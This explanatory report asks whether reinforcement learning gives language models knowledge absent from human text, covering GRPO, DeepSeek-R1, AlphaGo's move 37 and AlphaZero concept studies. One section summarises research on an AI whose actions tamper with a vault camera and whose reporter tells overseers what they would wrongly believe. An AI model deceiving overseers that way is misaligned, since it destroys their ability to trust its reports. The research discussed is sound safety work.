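# Does reinforcement learning give AI models knowledge that is not in human writing?

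## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. The result is a *base model*. Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did before a success. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, come from this stage.

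A base model learns from human writing, but reinforcement learning can use a program that checks answers, and that program can reward an answer no person has ever given. AlphaZero became far better at chess than human players in this way, learning by playing against itself without ever seeing a human game. A language model starts from human text, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes it beyond what that text contains. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "knowledge that is not in human writing".

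### Training by imitation

Write $\pi_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Pretraining lowers a quantity called cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{human text}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

For each token in a passage, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer chose. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model on example answers, applies the same formula to a smaller and more selective set of texts. In this report, "imitation" refers to both kinds of training.

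Suppose that after a certain phrase, human writers continue with word A 70% of the time and word B 30% of the time. A model's average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives exactly those probabilities. If it instead gives 5% to word C, which nobody writes, and takes that 5% from A and B in proportion, the loss rises to 0.66. The increase is the same whether C is gibberish or the start of a better idea than anything A or B leads to. In general, cross-entropy equals the entropy of the human text, which is constant, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's distribution and the human one. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by matching the human distribution exactly.

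A mimic of this kind can still write new things. A model that fits thousands of authors at once can combine a chemist's fact with a programmer's trick in a sentence that nobody has written, and real networks generalise from their data as well as memorising it. But nothing in the formula favours new statements that are true over ones that are false.

### Training on outcomes

Outcome-based reinforcement learning raises a different quantity, the expected reward:

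$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q, o)]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $o$ is the whole text that the model writes in response, and $R$ is the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a simple version in which $R$ is 1 if a program finds the final answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. When a program checks the answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The text $o$ includes the *chain of thought*, the workings that a reasoning model writes before its answer, but $R$ depends only on the final answer.

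The two objectives are closer in form than they look. To improve $J$, the training adjusts $\theta$ along

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,o)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)]$$

which is again a push on the log-probability of some text. Under imitation the text comes from people and every passage counts. Here the text comes from the model itself, and it counts in proportion to its reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure example of reinforcement learning. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it without supervised fine-tuning on human examples. They used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the working between the right tags. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one; for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. They skipped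 the human examples because, they argued, copying human reasoning caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, averaged over single attempts. This large gain does not settle whether their argument was right, because a model would also score higher if it had only become more reliable at reasoning it could already do, which researchers call behaviour sharpening.

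The algorithm that DeepSeek used, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, is now common, and its arithmetic makes the indifference to the steps concrete. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

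Training makes attempts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

Take eight attempts at a problem, two of which reach the right number. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Suppose that one of the correct attempts reads like a textbook, while the other gets there in a private shorthand, half of it in another language. Both receive +1.73. A wrong attempt that follows the textbook for forty lines and then drops a minus sign receives −0.58 on all forty lines, including the sound ones. (Over many problems sound steps should still come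 out ahead, because they lead to right answers more often.)

The size of the push depends on how rare success is. With groups of 16, the number DeepSeek used, the formula gives:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

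So training strongly reinforces a lone success, which helps unusual ideas that work. But a group without a single success, as in the top row, teaches the model nothing about that question (implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero rather than undefined). The model also generates all the attempts itself. If a base model would write the needed solution once in a million tries, a group of 16 has about a 0.0016% chance of containing it. Training can still reach that solution, but only if successes on other problems first change the model enough to make it more likely. Much of the dispute among researchers is about how often that happens in practice.

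Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty, $\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, typically the one from which training began. Since that reference learned by imitation, the penalty indirectly pulls the model back towards human text. This pull can be weak. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the reference moved along with the model. *AgentMath* (2025), a project that trained models to use tools in mathematics, left the penalty out to encourage exploration.

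Training that does not reward a model for imitating human text does not necessarily lead it away from human methods. A model that starts with those methods and succeeds with them is rewarded for using them.

### The claim that experience goes further

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is the best-known statement of the optimistic view. It is by David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because high-quality human data is running out and, by definition, does not contain new theorems or technologies. They say human ratings do not solve the problem either, because a rater who judges an idea before anyone has tried it will mark down a good idea he fails to appreciate. They want rewards to come instead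 from consequences in the world, such as exam results, a resting heart rate or the measured strength of a material.

Silver and Sutton use history to illustrate the limits of imitation. An agent that learned from the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and an agent from 1,000 years ago through God. People got past those explanations by testing ideas against the world, and they think an AI system must do the same. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

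They also expect the medium of thought to change. They think human language is "highly unlikely" to be the best medium for computation, and that a system that learns from experience could find others. They concede that this may make future systems harder to interpret.

The essay mainly proposes a research programme, and its examples support weaker claims than the ones it makes. A hundred million machine-made proofs are new texts, but each might still consist of familiar steps. The essay also doesn't separate several kinds of novelty (theorems, strategies, ways of thinking, languages of thought) for which the evidence is very different.

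### Four things that could be new

"Non-human knowledge" can mean a new *result*, such as a theorem, a proof or a numerical answer that nobody had before. It can also mean a new *strategy*, a way of going about a task. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move was strong, and it surprised both Lee and the commentators.

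It can also mean a new internal *concept*. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task, with everything irrelevant to that task removed. They look for concepts as directions in a network's activations (the lists of numbers its layers pass to one another) and count a direction as a concept only if it can help another network learn. Finally, a model could produce a new *word* or use an old one in a new way. For example, its chain of thought might start to use "mirror" for some step in algebra. Researchers call this move away from ordinary usage language drift.

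None of these guarantees any of the others. A new theorem can come from patiently applying old methods. A strange word may be another name for a familiar step, or noise that happened to appear in rewarded attempts. A concept can also exist without a word for it. Schut and colleagues found the concepts they drew from AlphaZero hard to label without oversimplifying, and they describe one of them only roughly, in terms of piece manoeuvres that span the whole board.

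The training method alone does not determine whether a model's knowledge is new to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in AlphaZero's network, although the program was trained without human games. Superhuman performance also need not involve new knowledge. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. A chess engine that wins because it examines more positions may be relying only on computing power.

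### Three tests of newness

For any of these four things one can then ask what "new" means, and there are at least three tests in use.

One is absence from human writing, which is the most literal reading of the question. It is very hard to apply because nobody can search everything people have written, and a search for exact words misses the same idea worded differently.

Another test, for models that went through both stages of training, is whether the base model could have produced the same thing in a practical number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so a base model could in principle write any text, including a proof of any provable theorem. Researchers therefore count attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one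 of $k$ sampled attempts is correct.

The most demanding test is whether people can understand the thing once they have it in front of them, with time and help.

A chess position from the study of AlphaZero's concepts shows that these tests can give different answers. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. According to Schut and colleagues, most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn on the edge of the board with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan takes the pressure off the black king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

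On absence from the human record, the plan probably passes. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with its activations on human games, and the comparison suggests that the underlying concept is missing from human play. (They compared games. A remark in some old annotation would not have shown up.)

Reach is harder to define for AlphaZero, because it has no base model. The closest equivalent is an earlier, weaker copy of the same network. The move itself is within reach of anything that can play legal chess. A beginner who picks at random among a few dozen legal moves will sometimes play it, but will not follow it with the right moves for the rest of the plan. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that they searched for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero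 of clearly different strength disagreed about the best move. They then taught each concept to earlier copies of the network that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions for that concept. Those copies did not have the concept in any useful sense. After 50 passes over a small set of examples, they reached a level that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 100,000 passes to reach. Whether something is "out of reach" thus depends on whether one samples from the weaker model, trains it further by trial and error, or shows it examples.

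The plan is not alien in the sense of being beyond human understanding. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions of this kind and afterwards found more of its moves in positions they had not seen. Four is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a strong player can learn a plan from a handful of examples even when it is missing from centuries of human play.

### Why it matters what a model knows

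If every fact in a model had come from human writing, someone could in principle check whatever the model told its users. Much of the concern about non-human knowledge is about losing that check. The clearest treatment is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. The paper describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

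Some actions produce a video that looks good even though the result is bad. For example, a robber could fool the camera and take the diamond. If the predictor forecasts that video correctly because the actions will lead to tampering, then the tampering must be represented somewhere in its internal computation, and in that sense the network "knows" about it. The natural remedy is to add a second output to the network, called a *reporter*, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using easy cases in which people are sure of the answer.

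Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers in words. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. On the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the people who wrote the labels made mistakes, the human simulator even has a lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

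The two reporters give different answers only where the model knows something relevant to the question that the questioner does not. This is a much weaker condition than the model having non-human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which a human operator runs the vault and tries to fool a human observer. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. The trick is within human knowledge, since the observer would understand it at once if somebody explained it, yet a reporter that simulates the observer still gives the wrong answer. A language model that has read a log file its user has not opened is in the same position as the operator.

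Knowledge absent from all human text is thus enough to separate the two reporters if it bears on the question, but it isn't necessary. Such knowledge does make the problem harder. In the operator's case, the operator can write the labels. The simple human simulator then gets some training cases wrong, so training selects against it. But a stronger simulator, which reasons as well as possible with human concepts and so checks all hundred weaknesses, still fits every label that a human operator can supply. It fails when the system uses an attack based on physics that no human understands, such as an effect in the camera's transistors, and nobody can write the label for such an attack.

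Christiano and colleagues consider whether AI assistants could do science quickly enough to keep human understanding level with the model's. They doubt that this always works, because training a network to predict something may be far easier than finding an explanation people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Their argument is deliberately a worst-case one, so they look for any coherent story in which a training method fails and do not estimate how likely that story is.

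In the story, the vault's predictor learned by predicting camera images, with no reward, so rewards are not the only way a model can gain knowledge that people lack. They are an obvious possible source of such knowledge in language models because the rest of the training data is mostly human text. A person who asks about the diamond can understand the answer "it is gone" without understanding the physics behind the theft, so knowledge can create this problem even when it is well within human comprehension.

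## Game-playing systems trained by self-play

Board games are an unusually good test of whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what people know. People have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can check what human players did. Every game also ends in a result, so researchers can judge an unfamiliar move by results instead of opinion.

### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in Go, in the second game of their match on 10 March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's running report on the match, mentions several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators. The best remembered is move 37. Fan Hui, a professional who had played AlphaGo before Lee did, says in a text on Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it. He adds that AlphaGo calculated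 the chance of a human choosing it as one in ten thousand.

AlphaGo could make that estimate because its training began with human games. According to Google DeepMind, the developers first showed it thousands of expert games so that it could learn how people play, then had it play thousands of games against versions of itself and learn from its mistakes. Its policy network proposes moves, and its value network predicts the winner. AlphaGo was trained in the same two stages as many reasoning models today, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning.

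During a game, AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search. It follows many possible continuations, and at each position $s$ along the way it tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried this move there, $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those tries, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. After 10,000 passes, a move that the search has tried 100 times gets a bonus of about 0.30 if its probability is 30%, but only about 0.0001 if its probability is one in ten thousand. The less probable move needs better results to make up the difference. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey concludes that Move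 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

If a program only imitated human players and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, it would have a 63% chance of playing it at least once in 10,000 samples. But it would have no way to distinguish move 37 from other rare moves, most of which are bad. AlphaGo chose the move by looking ahead and by using estimates of who was winning, which it had learned from its own games.

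In a statement after the match, reprinted by History of Information, Google said AlphaGo found solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". By Fan's account, move 37 is one that players learn to avoid. If so, people had a rule against the move, and the rule was wrong in this position.

### Search and self-play without human games

DeepMind's next system, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned Go without any human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, describes how the chess version trains. (One of the co-authors is Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.) The network starts with random parameters. For any position it outputs $p$, a probability for each move, and $v$, the expected result of the game. Before each move of a training game, the program runs 800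 simulations with the help of the network, and it then favours the moves that it examined most. Training afterwards adjusts the network so that $v$ comes closer to the actual result and $p$ comes closer to $\pi$, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\pi^{\top} \log p \;+\; \text{value and regularisation terms}$$

The first term is a cross-entropy, which a language model also minimises when it imitates human text. AlphaZero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger player, which is the same network aided by 800 simulations.

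Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 5%. The search tries both, and because the lines after B turn out well, it spends 500 of its 800 simulations on B and 200 on A. These shares, 62.5% for B and 25% for A, become the network's new targets. After training on them, the network gives B a higher probability than A, so the next search in such a position spends more simulations further down that line, where it may find something even better. The improved search also produces better games, whose results make the value estimates more accurate.

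Sharper probabilities also let the search look further ahead. An untrained network spreads its probability evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. After a million training steps, the networks in three of McGrath and colleagues' runs had narrowed this to the equivalent of about seven or eight equally likely moves. If every position were like the first one, 800 simulations would cover all the plausible lines to a depth of just over two turns (moves by one side) at the start of training and just over three at the end. Kramnik noticed that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactics before long-term positional play, which the researchers attribute to the deepening search. However, the difference between the two kinds of skill was slight in their test matches.

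A search can raise a move's probability only if it examines that move. During training, the program therefore adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network currently gives a low probability.

### Human concepts in the network

To find out what such a network learns, McGrath and colleagues used *linear probes*. A probe takes the activations in one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and tries to predict something that chess players care about. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. If a probe predicts well, the layer contains the information in an easily accessible form. They took some of the concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 more themselves, including forks and pins. They repeated the exercise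 for every layer and for many saved versions of the network. For a concept with a continuous scale, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's true value in position $m$, $g_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

From 64,000 training steps onwards, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. The probes could read many concepts from roughly the same point in training, around step 32,000. Probes of the raw board and of an untrained network did much worse for many concepts, so the training must have made the difference. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations from piece counts alone, and the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners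 learn. Before Kramnik saw any of these measurements, he looked at games between successive versions and also recognised familiar lessons. He found that the version from step 32,000 handled material well and that the version from step 64,000 handled king safety better.

AlphaZero learned much of what human chess players know without access to human games. Its play developed differently, at least in the openings. Nearly all recorded games before 1800 begin with the king's pawn moving two squares forward, and players added alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with every first move equally likely and then narrowed its choice.

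The match with human concepts was incomplete, and some concepts, many of them about pawns, hardly showed up. An $r^2$ of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, which could come from noise, the limits of a simple probe, or knowledge that Stockfish lacks. Probing cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a probe needs a concept that somebody has already defined. Probes also measure correlation, so a high score does not prove that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves.

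Some concepts appeared in AlphaZero and then faded. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after more than 100,000 training steps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien". McGrath and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations for AlphaZero. The network may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

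A gap between a network and a human concept can easily be mistaken for new knowledge. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish extends its search during exchanges, so its score can leave out the pending capture. AlphaZero may stop searching halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. The disagreement came from this difference in search, which any club player would understand.

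### Concepts missing from human games

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead of from human labels. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. If a concept motivates that choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. They therefore look for a list of weights $v$, a *concept vector*, that meets this condition at every step and uses as few activations as possible:

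$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen and the rejected line. The term $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimizing it favours vectors with many zeros. As written, the all-zero vector would be the solution, so the difference has to exceed some positive margin. The problem is convex, so any solution that no nearby vector improves on is also the best one overall.

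For example, suppose a layer has three activations, the margin is 1, and the chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, −3). The smallest vector that satisfies the inequality is (0, 0, −1/3), so the concept looks like avoiding whatever the third activation measures. If a second rejected line gives a difference of (2, 0, 1), the smallest vector that satisfies both inequalities is (1/2, 0, 0), and the concept now looks like seeking whatever the first activation measures. Because one comparison can point to the wrong concept, Schut and colleagues also use rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. They reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something and ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

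A layer in the main body of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations. With so many weights to adjust and comparatively few inequalities to satisfy, some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not it corresponds to a useful idea. The method therefore relies heavily on later filters to remove vectors that don't.

The researchers first filter the vectors for teachability, keeping one only if a weaker network, the student, improves after training on positions that illustrate it. They report that a random vector produces no improvement.

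The other filter, for novelty, keeps a vector only if it contains information that is present in the space of AlphaZero's games and absent from the space of human games. To choose the layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and measured the *rank* of the resulting activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. They did this for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games had the lower rank as raw board positions, but the higher rank in the last layer of the network's main body and in the layer that selects moves.

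A vector that passes this filter may still not represent an idea that is new to people. The network that processes both sets of games learned only from AlphaZero's games, so it may well distinguish more finely between positions like those it trained on.

### What four grandmasters learned

The study with people tested whether strong players could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve positions that illustrated several concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves at a higher rate in the new positions than in the first set, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and treat the result as a proof of concept.

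That caution is justified. If each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would rise one time in sixteen. Everyone received the teaching, so each player's score can be compared only with their own earlier score. Some of the gain could come from practice with the format or from easier positions in the last phase.

The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. In AlphaZero's solutions, the answer is often a slow move away from the obvious attack, and a player who noticed only that pattern would do better afterwards. Another group could study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts to test this. The experiment with student networks included a roughly similar control, using random vectors, so in this respect its evidence is stronger than the evidence from the grandmasters.

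Even if the players did learn the concepts themselves, it is unclear in what sense those concepts were non-human. Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" both for knowledge people lack and for new ways of reasoning with knowledge they have. They found that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They conjecture that human players have prior expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero formed its own. If so, much of what AlphaZero adds is a better sense of when a familiar idea applies.

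The Berlin Defence, a reply for Black in a very old chess opening called the Ruy Lopez, is a precedent for this. According to McGrath and colleagues, players long considered it slightly worse than the usual reply, until Kramnik championed it at the top level and it became fashionable. AlphaZero came to prefer it quite quickly in two of the researchers' four training runs and settled on the traditional reply in the other two, so chance plays a part in what self-play finds. The full merits of the Berlin Defence were missing from human play before Kramnik, but they are better described as undiscovered than as non-human. The same is probably true of the plans that the four grandmasters learned.

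A concept passed the experiment's filters only if it could be read as a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations and if a weaker network, and then a person, could learn it from examples. AlphaZero may also contain knowledge that people cannot learn, but this method would not detect it.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

If AlphaGo and its successors revealed good ideas that people had merely overlooked, human players should have improved once they saw them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested this on more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been after KataGo's own choice, and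 they defined the move's quality as 100% minus that difference. They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database.

Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and superhuman programs became available. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues then estimated how quality depended on the period and on whether a move was the one that made its game new, with adjustments for the player and the move number. Their coefficients imply these differences, in percentage points of winning chance:

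| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The move that makes the game new | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, professionals' new moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than their other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 points, because new moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Move quality rose even among the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60% of the total. It also rose for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached positions that have never occurred before, so players can hardly have memorised the answers. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's best line. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to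 the database, as if those games had come before AlphaGo, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the new programs, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question open. The study also measures quality with KataGo, a program of the same family. Players who practise with such programs may come to favour the same moves as KataGo, including any mistaken ones, which would raise their scores without making them stronger. Still, a sharp change after 66 flat years is hard to explain without the programs. The tests against memorisation suggest that players learned some general lessons. Humans must have been able to understand these lessons, even though generations of professionals had missed them.

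Such ideas become part of the human record once people play and write about them. A language model that trains on recent Go commentary can then learn by imitation what AlphaGo had to find through search.

### Which conditions language models share

Self-play worked in these games under conditions that language models meet only in part. One condition is an exact simulator. The rules of chess determine the position after any move, so a program can look many moves ahead without error. Formal mathematics and programming come close to this, because a proof checker computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step, and a computer can run code and record which tests it passes. No comparable simulator exists for a medical treatment or a negotiation.

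Games are also easy to produce in large numbers. The training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied used 4,096 positions at each of a million steps, or about four billion positions (with repeats), and no person had to judge any of them. Language models can also practise without human judges where a program checks the answers, although a long chain of thought takes much more computation to generate than a chess move.

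A game has a clear winner, and a checkmate counts as a win however the player reached it. Mathematics problems with known answers offer a similar but less reliable check, because a model can reach the right number through a bad argument. A proof checker solves this problem by checking the argument itself. For an essay or a business plan, the only check is usually someone's opinion.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Even when both sides move at random, one of them sometimes wins, so AlphaZero could learn from its earliest games. In contrast, a language model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a hard problem if it fails every attempt. Developers can choose easier problems, but someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

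Language models also need a different starting point from AlphaZero. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because a chess position offers only a few dozen legal moves and random games still finish. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and random tokens would almost never form a correct proof. It needs to learn from human text first, so it is more like AlphaGo, which first learned from human games.

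AlphaGo's network was trained on human games, but its tree search could still select a move to which the network gave a very low probability. GRPO has no such search, so it can reinforce an unusual step only if the model happens to take that step in a successful attempt.

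## Sampling tests of reasoning models against their base models

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a base model gives a correct response a probability of exactly zero, the model trained from it by reinforcement learning will too. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and that response never appears among them.

The theorem does not strictly apply to any real language model, because these models give every token a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. A response whose probability is below the threshold can in principle appear during training, but rarely will. The practical question is how rare a solution can be before reinforcement learning fails to learn it.

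### The ideal result and the available samples

Ideal training would find the best possible distribution of responses to each question. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, that is the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}[R(q,o)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\; e^{R(q,o)/\beta}}{Z}$$

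where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. It becomes $\beta\,(\log Z - \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*))$, which is largest when the KL divergence is zero, and that happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. (Wu and colleagues use the same result, but their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.)

If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the ideal trained model solves the problem about 2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the success rate is 99.8%. DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001 would allow even larger changes.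 So in principle, a KL penalty does not prevent training from turning a very rare solution into the usual one.

But the formula assumes that training somehow knows which responses are correct. Real training has to find them by sampling:

| Base model's success rate | Ideal success rate, β = 0.1 | Ideal success rate, β = 0.05 | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | over 99.99% | 81% |
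| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.99% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.99% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.0016% |

In the bottom row, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. Training on other problems would have to double the solution's probability about 13 times to raise it to one in 100. Roughly one group in seven would then contain a success.

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, so their relative frequencies stay the same. If the base model writes a textbook solution a thousand times as often as an unusual one that also works, so does the ideal trained model. The formula also never makes a correct response less likely, so ideal training never makes a problem harder to solve by repeated sampling, though real training sometimes does.

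### A preference for solutions near the starting model

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without the penalty to supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran each method with many settings so they could compare models that did equally well on the new task.

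The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost many of theirs. The loss depended mainly on how far a model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in the loss of abilities in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning moved the outputs less for the same gain on the new task.

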